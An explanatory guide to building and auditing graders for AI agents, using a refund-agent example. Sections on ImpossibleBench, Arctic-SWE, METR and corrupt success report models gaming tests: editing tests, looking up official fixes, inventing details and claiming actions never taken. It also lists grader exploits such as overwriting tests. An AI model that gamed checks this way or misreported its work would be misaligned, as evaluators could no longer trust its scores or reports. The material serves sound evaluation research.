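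Handing over cases also costs money. If 400 tickets a week involve more than $100 and each takes a staff member ten minutes, the $100 rule uses about 67 staff hours a week. The economics of incomplete contracts suggests that authority over cases the contract doesn't cover should go to whichever party's decisions affect the joint result more. A person's judgement is usually worth the wait for a $900 refund, but rarely for a $15 one.

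The scoring rule has to change as well. A ticket scores 1 only if the agent closes it. If 2,000 of the 20,000 tickets meet a condition for handing over, an agent that follows its instructions can't score above 90%, while one that breaks them could reach 100%. The owner could leave justified handovers out of the count. To keep an agent from raising its score by handing over every difficult ticket, the staff who receive a ticket should record whether it met one of the conditions, and an unjustified handover should score 0.

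Those records also help her revise the specification. If staff have settled the same kind of gift-card case the same way 30 times, she can add their answer as a rule and let the agent handle the next one.

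## Checking that the grader measures the task

Under the shop's revised rule, a ticket scores 1 for a correct payment, a justified refusal or a justified handover. The program that applies this rule can misjudge runs even if the rule is sound. The owner can find many of its errors before she tests any agent by having the program grade work whose quality she already knows.

### Task validity and outcome validity

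A score can mislead because the task or the grader is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a condition for each. A test has *task validity* if agents with the ability it is meant to measure can solve its tasks and agents without that ability can't. It has *outcome validity* if the grader reports success whenever the agent did the task, and only then.

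| | Score too high | Score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | Every test ticket deserves a full refund, so an agent that never reads the order solves them all | The order is missing from the test database, so no agent can solve the ticket |
| Outcome validity fails | The grader passes a payment on the wrong order | The grader expects one payment of $60 and fails two payments of $30 |

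Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist* and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. Seven failed at least one check on task validity, and seven failed at least one on outcome validity. These counts don't separate minor faults from serious ones. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, failed on task validity because an agent can score 100% without finishing any of the jobs. The findings describe the benchmarks as of early 2025, and later versions may differ.

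SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. An agent could list and overwrite the files in the archive without the password, so it could replace every test with a check that 1 equals 1. The shop's owner should keep the expected results for her tickets somewhere the agent can't reach.

A changing environment can make an agent's score too low. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and its browser tasks depended on live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke, and one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low. Frozen copies of the sites would have prevented this.

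### What to check in each type of grader

The simplest graders match text. A grader that requires the exact string "$60" fails an agent that writes "60 dollars". If the grader instead accepts any reply containing "$60", it passes "we do not owe you $60" and a reply that lists every amount from $1 to $100. The checklist covers these cases and recommends answers that are hard to guess. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, a few tasks require only that certain text from the database appear in the reply, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

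*Unit tests* run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They miss any fault that those inputs don't trigger. One task in SWE-bench, a set of bug reports from open-source Python projects, concerns a curve-fitting function that mishandles missing data. The test removes the x and y values from the same rows, so it passes a faulty fix that drops missing values from the x list and the y list separately. That fix stops with an error if only one list has a missing value. Zhu and colleagues recommend that people review the tests and measure how much of the code the tests run.

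Random inputs can catch more faults, but only if they vary in ways that expose them. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares their output with a reference program's on arrays of random numbers. The arrays' shapes and layouts in memory did not vary. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write further tests, checked those tests by hand and applied them to programs from an earlier study. They found that the original grader had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In some tasks, the inputs hardly affect the right answer. One task takes the average of a softmax, a function whose n outputs always add up to 1, so the right answer is 1/n whatever the input.

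Other graders compare the final state of a database with the expected one. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request, for example because the ticket is non-refundable. The grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that prints the whole database scores 40%. On the retail tasks, which include fewer refusals, an agent that does nothing scores 6%. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they count it as a fault in the grader. Both descriptions fit, and the test's owner can fix the problem without choosing between them.

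A state grader should accept every correct final state and check that everything else stayed as it was. It also needs reliable evidence of the state. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into web applications. For one kind of attack, its grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP, which can appear there without the database ever running it. This mistake raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

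Model judges can accept wrong answers that look reasonable. WebArena tests agents on websites, and one of its tasks is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. The checklist calls for evidence that a judge is accurate, gives the same verdict each time it grades the same work, matches human judgments, and is hard to manipulate with replies written to influence its verdict.

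Agreement with people can look better than it is. Suppose a person and a model judge each pass 85% of the refund agent's runs, but pick those runs at random. They will still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two agree on 80% of runs, κ is (0.80 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.22. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and related topics and found that 26 gave no statistic of this kind. The share without one may be lower in the whole field, because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different faults. In an experiment that Caban cites, human raters reached a κ of 0.835 with each other, but a grader that matched substrings reached only 0.049 with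 them. A single small language model reached 0.567 and a panel of three models reached 0.432, so adding judges doesn't necessarily help.

### Submissions with known results

The owner can test her grader on 200 old tickets in a copy of the shop's systems. Staff have already established what should happen on each ticket: pay the full price on 90, pay part of it on 30, refuse on 50 and hand over on 30. The first version of the grader passes a run if the order's entries in the payment ledger exactly match the expected ones. The table gives invented results before and after she repairs the grader.

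| Submission | First version | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 40% | 0% |
| Picks a full refund, a refusal or a handover at random | 42% | 28% |
| Always refunds the full price | 45% | 45% |
| Staff's correct solution | 94% | 100% |
| Another correct solution, which pays in two parts | 40% | 100% |
| Staff's correct solution, followed by deleting the customer's earlier complaints | 94% | 0% |

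The do-nothing agent passes the 80 tickets on which the agent should make no payment. The owner fixes this by requiring an email explaining each refusal and a note giving the reason for each handover.

After that repair, the random agent still passes 28% of tickets because it sometimes guesses the right action, which isn't a fault in the grader. She can calculate this rate in advance, and if the random agent scored well above it, she would look for another fault. An agent that always refunds the full price scores 45%, so a real agent that scores 50% has shown very little ability to judge claims. She should report the 28% and 45% figures beside the real agent's score.

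The staff's solution should score 100%, but it fails on 12 tickets. Each failure means that the task, the grader or the solution is wrong. In these 12 cases, the customers paid in euros but the grader expects dollars. Until this is fixed, even a perfect agent can score at most 94%.

Testing the grader with one correct solution doesn't show whether it accepts others. A second solution that splits each payment in two, such as $60 into two payments of $30, is worth as much to the customer, but it fails on all 120 tickets that need a payment because the ledger entries differ. Comparing total amounts instead of individual entries fixes the problem. Without this second test, the grader would partly measure how closely an agent copied the staff's methods.

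The easiest way to make a plausible wrong solution is to add one mistake to a correct one. For example, a solution that also deletes the customer's complaints violates the agent's instructions but leaves the ledger correct, so the first version of the grader passes it. The repaired version compares the whole database with the original, apart from a list of fields the agent may change. The owner should also test the grader with a payment on the wrong order, a handover with a false reason, and the email that promises money without any payment. If one of these passes, the grader will also pass a real agent that makes the same mistake.

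Such tests are easy to run, but of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA reported results for anything like a trivial agent. Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made them a condition of release for *FDE-Bench*, a benchmark of 136 tasks in which an agent writes or repairs the configuration files that get a piece of software running. They accept a task only if a reference solution passes and three simple submissions fail: the untouched starting files, a mechanical copy of the specification's requirements, and a generic program that only answers on the right network port. If a submission crashes the test, they record an error rather than a failure, since a crash doesn't show that the grader would have rejected the work. They also have records of a second correct solution passing on 132 of the tasks.

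The copying test exists because the first specifications mistakenly included 58 of the 61 values that the hidden checks tested for. A program that copied out those values solved the pilot tasks without any understanding.

Partial credit also needs a baseline. FDE-Bench gives a system a quarter point each for building, becoming ready, behaving correctly and meeting the specification. On tasks that start from a broken configuration, the untouched files average 0.42 because parts of the system already work, so an agent with that average may have repaired nothing. On tasks that start from scratch, the untouched files average 0.004.

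### Replay grading

An agent's final message may be false, and the system it leaves running may depend on steps that nobody could repeat. Ding and colleagues avoid relying on either by using *replay grading*, which rebuilds the result in a clean environment. The software collects only the files that the task names as the submission, then shuts down the agent's environment. It puts the collected files on top of a clean copy of the starting files, builds the system afresh and runs hidden checks on it. In symbols,

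score(w) = Φ(C, Deploy(Π(w), F)).

Here w is everything in the agent's workspace, Π(w) is the part that counts as the submission, F is the clean starting files, C is the set of hidden checks, and Φ turns their results into a score. If the agent started a service by hand but didn't include it in the configuration files, the rebuilt system won't have it, so the agent gets no credit for it.

For the refund agent, the submission could be its list of refunds, emails and handovers. The grader would load a clean copy of the shop's database, carry out the listed actions and compare the result with the expected one. If the agent had typed "refunded" into a ticket without making a payment, that edit would not carry over to the clean copy.

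Replay can also hide damage, because the score depends only on Π(w). If the list contains only refunds, emails and handovers, an agent that deletes a customer's complaints still passes, because the clean copy still has them. The owner also needs to check the log of the original run. Verdicts can also vary between replays, since a slow server can make a correct system miss a time limit. Ding and colleagues replayed correct solutions to 30 tasks more than once and got matching results, but they have not measured how often verdicts change across the whole benchmark.

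### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Even a carefully built benchmark may have faulty tests. For SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.

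The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, all of which the model had often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all the other tasks were sound, an agent that solved every problem but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. An audit of this sample also gives little evidence of how often the tests accept incorrect work.

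Other errors pushed scores up. All the models that OpenAI tested for memorisation could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't clearly ask for, and correctly identified it as part of a later release of the software. A faulty test can favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that solves the problem independently.

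OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each task, and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions made correct work fail, while tests that covered too little let incomplete work pass. Poor coverage was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

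If the engineers are right, at most 65.9% of the tasks are sound. The best model passed 80.3%, so broken tasks that it passed must make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Poor test coverage could explain about nine of those percentage points. On the rest, the model presumably guessed what the hidden tests required or had memorized it.

Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley scored at or near 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

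### Correcting a score for grader error

If a grader can't be fixed, its owner may still be able to correct the score. Zhu and colleagues give an example with BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, in which 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. If m is the measured score and e the error rate, they estimate the true score as

e + (1 − 2e) × m.

For the leading system, with a measured score of 74.9%, this gives 69.1%. The formula assumes that 11.65% of passes and 11.65% of failures are wrong. If we instead assume that the grader fails 11.65% of correct answers and passes 11.65% of incorrect ones, the estimate is (m − e) / (1 − 2e), or 82.5%. The same error rate lowers the score by about six points or raises it by about eight, depending on whether it is a percentage of the passes and failures or of the correct and incorrect answers.

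Auditing a grader's passes and failures separately makes it possible to correct an agent's score for grading errors. Suppose a refund agent scores 85%, and careful review of a random sample from each group finds that 10% of the passes and 20% of the failures were graded incorrectly. The corrected score is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 79.5%. This correction applies only to this agent, because another agent may make mistakes that the grader misses more often.

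### A score belongs to a model and its harness

The *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task and controls what information the model can retain between steps. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model's level of effort.

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores under two harnesses, published on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at each reasoning effort setting.

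| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

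Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, still a large improvement. According to The Decoder, Sol scored so low because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context tripled Sol's score. ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

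Both positions are reasonable because the harnesses serve different purposes. A common harness helps compare models under the same conditions, while a provider's own harness better shows what its model can do in a product. The owner should test the combination of model and harness that the shop will run. If her software removes the order record from the model's context after 20 tool calls, the agent may fail long tickets however good the model is. She should record the model version, harness, tools and budget with every score.

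### What a sound grader leaves open

Measurement theory, which psychologists developed largely for testing people, distinguishes several kinds of validity that a correct grader can't establish by itself. Caban applies three of them to agents. *Content validity* means the test covers everything it claims to measure. *Criterion validity* means scores correlate with an outside standard, such as performance in real use. *Construct validity* means the test measures the ability it is named after. Evidence for construct validity includes scores that rise with related measures but not with unrelated ones.

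The repaired refund grader could judge all 200 tickets correctly and still lack content validity if none of them involved a gift card. If the owner says the score measures how well the agent judges claims, the score should rise with staff ratings of how carefully the agent checked the evidence, and not just because the agent writes longer emails.

The customers in a test may be unrealistic too. Many tests use a language model to play the customer, and in a study of τ-bench that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model was used. Even if the grader were always correct, the score would still depend on that choice. Agreement between judges wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would all be reading the same unrealistic conversations.

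As a heuristic, Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the judging to estimate an upper limit on overall validity. With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the limit is 0.42. The three values measure different things (the overlap between two sets of tasks, the match between simulated and real results, and the agreement between judges), so it is unclear what an overall validity of 0.42 would mean. The more useful point is that an excellent grader can't make up for unrepresentative tasks.

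Testing with known submissions also catches only the mistakes that someone thought to include. Ding and colleagues tried three further attacks on their checks, none of which solved a task, but they had designed the attacks themselves. An agent under pressure to score well may find others, sometimes without being asked to. A programming agent can also write a patch that passes every test but that the project's maintainers would reject.

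Criterion validity requires evidence from outside the test. For the shop, that could be whether higher-scoring tickets lead to fewer disputed payments and more repeat orders. The 200 old tickets can't provide this evidence because they run on a copy of the database, where real customers don't place new orders.

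## Testing the metric against an agent that optimises it

An agent that trains on the repaired refund grader's score may find mistakes that the shop's owner never thought to test. She can check for this by increasing the optimisation pressure and comparing the score with evidence not used in the optimisation.

### Plotting the metric against a costlier measure

The owner needs a second measure, such as a careful review by staff, even though it is too expensive for everyday use. She optimises the agent on the metric in stages and plots both measures at each stage.

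Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using single answers from a language model. Human judgements were too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models in two ways, while tracking the gold model's score. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

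Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Both can depend on the size of the small reward model and its training data. In best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gold score is 0.76 when the small model picks the best of 10 answers, 0.83 with 43 answers, 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 60,000. The small model's own score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000.

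The owner should stop optimising when the costlier measure stops rising. A gap between the two curves is not in itself a reason to stop, because ordinary noise in a metric opens one from the first step while the true value keeps rising, as the calculation with 1,000 candidates showed. She should also plot each optimisation method separately, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it.

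The shape of the curves matters more than their exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

How far an owner can safely optimise depends on how much data went into the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain is at most

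σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons the grader is based on, K is the KL divergence that the owner allows, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise the ceiling on the gain and may exploit the grader's errors. A law of this form closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. With p = 1, it implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 38%.

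Those experiments scored single answers. With agents, researchers can also watch the gaming spread during training. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs. In one run, a model with 9 billion parameters could still look up later versions of each project, which contained the official fix, because the researchers had not yet blocked this. The model did so in about 5% of attempts at training step 10 and 99% by step 200. This added 0.30 to the average reward, where a solved task earns 1. A tester who read 20 attempts at step 10 would have seen the behaviour once on average.

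Training reward and held-out score can also diverge for reasons other than gaming. Between steps 250 and 450, a smaller model in the same project lost 13.4% of its score on held-out bugs, while its training reward fell only 3.4%. The training program retired each task once the model solved it eight times out of eight, and counted it as solved from then on. When Liu and colleagues re-scored a sample of retired tasks, the model averaged 0.95 at step 350 and 0.85 at step 500. The model was forgetting how to solve earlier tasks, so a stricter grader would not have helped.

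One way to optimise the refund agent is to try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score. The numbers here are invented.

| Prompts tried | Grader's score for the winner | Staff's score for the winner, 200 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% |
| 100 | 90% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 77% |

The owner would stop at 100 prompts, or perhaps at 10, since going from 10 to 100 gained her almost nothing. But each staff score has a standard error of about three points, so the fall from 81% to 77% could be chance. She would need about 770 reviewed tickets at each level for a fall of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence. She would need fewer if she used the same tickets at every level, because a hard ticket would then count against every prompt equally.

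### A grader that the agent never trains against

A *held-out grader* is one whose verdicts are never used to train the agent. It can use different tickets from the training grader, a different rule, or both. Grading new tickets by the same rule shows whether the agent has memorised the old ones, but it repeats any mistakes in the rule. Catching those mistakes takes a different rule. For example, the held-out grader might check bank confirmations where the training grader checks the payment ledger.

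The agent never trains against this grader, but its owner makes decisions with it. Suppose she compares 20 versions of the agent on 200 held-out tickets, and all 20 would succeed on 85% of tickets in the long run. Each measured score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 89.7% on average, although no version is better than any other. For k versions and a standard error of s, this false gain averages at most about

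s √(2 log k),

or 6.2 points in this case. Aouad and colleagues trace the square root in earlier over-optimisation laws to the same kind of analysis, of selection bias when people query the same data repeatedly.

The bound on the false gain grows slowly if the owner writes all her versions first and compares them once. Going from 20 versions to 400 raises it by 41%. It grows much faster if she uses each result to decide what to write next. Twenty rounds with two possible results each can lead to about a million different final versions, so the bound is about 13 points.

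A bigger set of tickets reduces these errors, but not those caused by the grader's rule. Suppose the held-out grader flags emails that promise money too early, and the owner rewrites the prompt until no more are flagged. The agent may have stopped making such promises, or it may now phrase them in a way the grader doesn't recognise. Each round of rewriting removes only the faults that the grader can detect.

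Careful researchers also use up held-out tests by selecting models on them. Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified scores to choose their final models and one of three sampling settings for each. Their smaller model's best score was 64.2% with one fixed setting and 65.0% with the setting they chose for it. They kept a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the final test.

The shop can do something similar with two sets of tickets. The owner consults the first set whenever she likes. She opens the second set only before a release, checks only whether the agent clears a threshold she set in advance, and then moves those tickets into the first set. New tickets are easy to get, since 20,000 arrive each week, but reviewing 200 of them at ten minutes each takes staff about 33 hours. She should also change the reviewers or the review method from time to time.

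### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

An agent can pass an ordinary task either by honest work or by gaming the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that ambiguity by using programming tasks whose tests a language model has altered to contradict the description of what the code should do. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the description and to stop and explain if the tests are flawed, so an honest agent scores 0%.

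The tasks based on SWE-bench kept only altered tests that both the original fix and the unrepaired program failed, which left 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the tests, although the instructions forbade editing. They had up to ten submissions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of 103 self-contained problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally gamed more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents gamed altered versions of easy tasks more often than altered versions of hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the behaviour.

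Changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, which already used the strict instructions, letting agents hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored those scores but still allowed some kinds of gaming.

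The problem has continued since these 2025 models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness (METR, 2026).

A pass proves gaming only if the task really is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, few passes remained, and most of those seemed to come from code flexible enough to satisfy unexpected tests, which isn't clearly dishonest.

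The shop's owner can make impossible tickets by switching off the payment service in a test copy of the shop. She gives the agent 60 tickets that each need a payment and counts a pass only if the records show a completed refund. An honest agent hands over all 60 and scores 0. If the agent passes none, its true rate of gaming on such tickets could still be as high as about 5%. She learns from this test what the agent does when honest work can't succeed, but not how many of last week's 17,000 passes were genuine.

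### Reading the logs

Testing the metric requires reading the agent's *logs*, which record everything the agent received, each step it took, what it submitted and how the grader judged it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decision to deploy an agent depends on inferring from its score that it has the ability the score suggests, that this ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent will use it safely. Any of these inferences can be false without changing the score.

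They recommend deciding first which inference to test, because that determines which errors matter. Someone looking for runs in which the agent deleted a database can check every flagged run by hand, so the search should avoid missing cases even if it raises false alarms. Someone estimating how common a behaviour is needs to limit both missed cases and false alarms. The log must include the full instructions, since a reader can't recognise a forbidden shortcut without knowing what was forbidden. People should check the labels on runs that weren't used to write the labelling rules. The last step is to compare how often gaming occurred in passed and failed runs. If nearly all of it occurred in failed runs, it can't have inflated the score much.

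Kirgis and colleagues applied this to the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service test, with 13 models. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the removed tasks must have been about 1.6%. Because they started from tasks that almost every agent failed, their search was much better at finding graders that reject good work than graders that accept bad work, so 40.0% may be too high.

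The logs also showed a difference between models that was not visible in their scores and would matter to the shop's owner. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

### Correct results by improper means

An agent can leave the database exactly as it should be and still have misled the customer or skipped a required check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. They ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 read every transcript. A success counted as clean only if the agent

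- took only actions that the policy allowed
- described the policy correctly
- did what it claimed to have done
- reported data accurately
- respected the customer's stated wishes
- answered her questions.

| Setting and model | Successes | Clean successes | Share of successes that were corrupt | Tasks with four clean successes in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 24% |
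| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 2% |

In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success but lower on clean success. Mistral-Large-3 often invented prices or flight details, while GPT-5 sometimes told a customer it would do something and then never did it.

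Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model. They checked only runs the judge had flagged, so the result can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5, which came out best, also judged its own transcripts, and this may have raised its score. The criteria treat all violations alike, so a refund agent that pays the right amount but calls a 30-day return period "one month" would fail, just like one that skipped the identity check.

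Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. This is their answer to the objection that only results matter and that an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability. If the refund agent pays without checking claims and 95% of the claims in the test happen to be valid, it will score well, but it will also pay invalid claims once dishonest customers notice and start submitting them.

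### How to score a run that gamed the test

An evaluator who finds gaming in the logs has to decide what to do with the score. Liu and colleagues ran a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 60 trials from SWE-bench Pro in the default setting, where agents could reach the internet and the project's later history. They ran another 60 trials with access to both blocked.

| | Default setting | Routes closed |
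|---|---|---|
| Trials resolved | 39 (65.0%) | 30 (50.0%) |
| Trials gamed | 19 | 0 |

All 19 gamed trials counted as resolved, giving a success rate of 65%, compared with 50% when the model couldn't game. Scoring those trials as failures would leave 20 honest successes, or 33%, but the model could probably have solved about half of the 19 honestly. The sample is small, and the 15-point difference between 65% and 50% has a standard error of about nine points if the trials are independent.

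Liu and colleagues also cite a larger audit by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which supports the same conclusion. In 63% of one model's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Closing both routes to the fix lowered that model's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of only about a sixth of its successes.

The choice of scoring rule changed METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon* by a factor of more than 20. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed.

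| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the trials with Qwen3.8-27B suggest is often false. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and would also bias the estimate if the model cheats mostly where honest work is failing. METR judged the model's abilities partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI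 had shared and from the long-term trend.

If the evaluator has the resources, the better remedy is to close the loophole the agent used, then rerun the tasks. Until then, the evaluator should report with any published score how many runs involved gaming and how it counted them.

### Whether better graders would be enough

Much of this evidence supports the view that evaluators should simply build better tests. Closing two routes eliminated the detected gaming in the Qwen3.8-27B trials, and hiding the tests nearly eliminated it in ImpossibleBench.

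Better grading also improves training. Liu and colleagues took 4,889 tasks whose tests had accepted plausible but wrong fixes, and trained one model with the original tests and another with stricter ones. By step 250, the model with stricter tests appeared to have mastered 29.0% of its training tasks, against 40.9% for the other model. But on held-out bugs it scored 59.1% at step 200, higher than the other model scored at any measured point up to step 350.

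The most complete example is in *Automating ML for Science*, where Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot with the original files, agents severely gamed the metric on 5 of 12 tasks, for instance by reporting only favourable cases or tuning the model on the test data. The team then built a stricter test, AGENT4SCI, in which the working agent never sees the test data. A separate evaluating agent runs the submitted work on those data, and an auditing agent reads the log. The auditors flagged no runs, and three different agents that re-audited half of each agent's runs agreed. The team had also fixed unclear data splits and missing scripts, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in gaming came from separating the roles.

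But evaluators often learn what to repair by reading logs, as the pilot illustrates. Kirgis and colleagues add that designers can't foresee every shortcut and will foresee fewer as tasks grow longer. Repairs can fail too. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the protection they thought was in place, because the program that applied it was designed to continue after an error. They caught this by checking whether the forbidden history was gone.

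Once a fault is known, the grader can test for it automatically. For example, if someone reading the logs finds that the refund agent sometimes pays before checking identity, the owner can have the grader test for this on every ticket, and nobody needs to look for it by eye again. People still need to read the logs to look for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

### Whether an agent can fool the log reader

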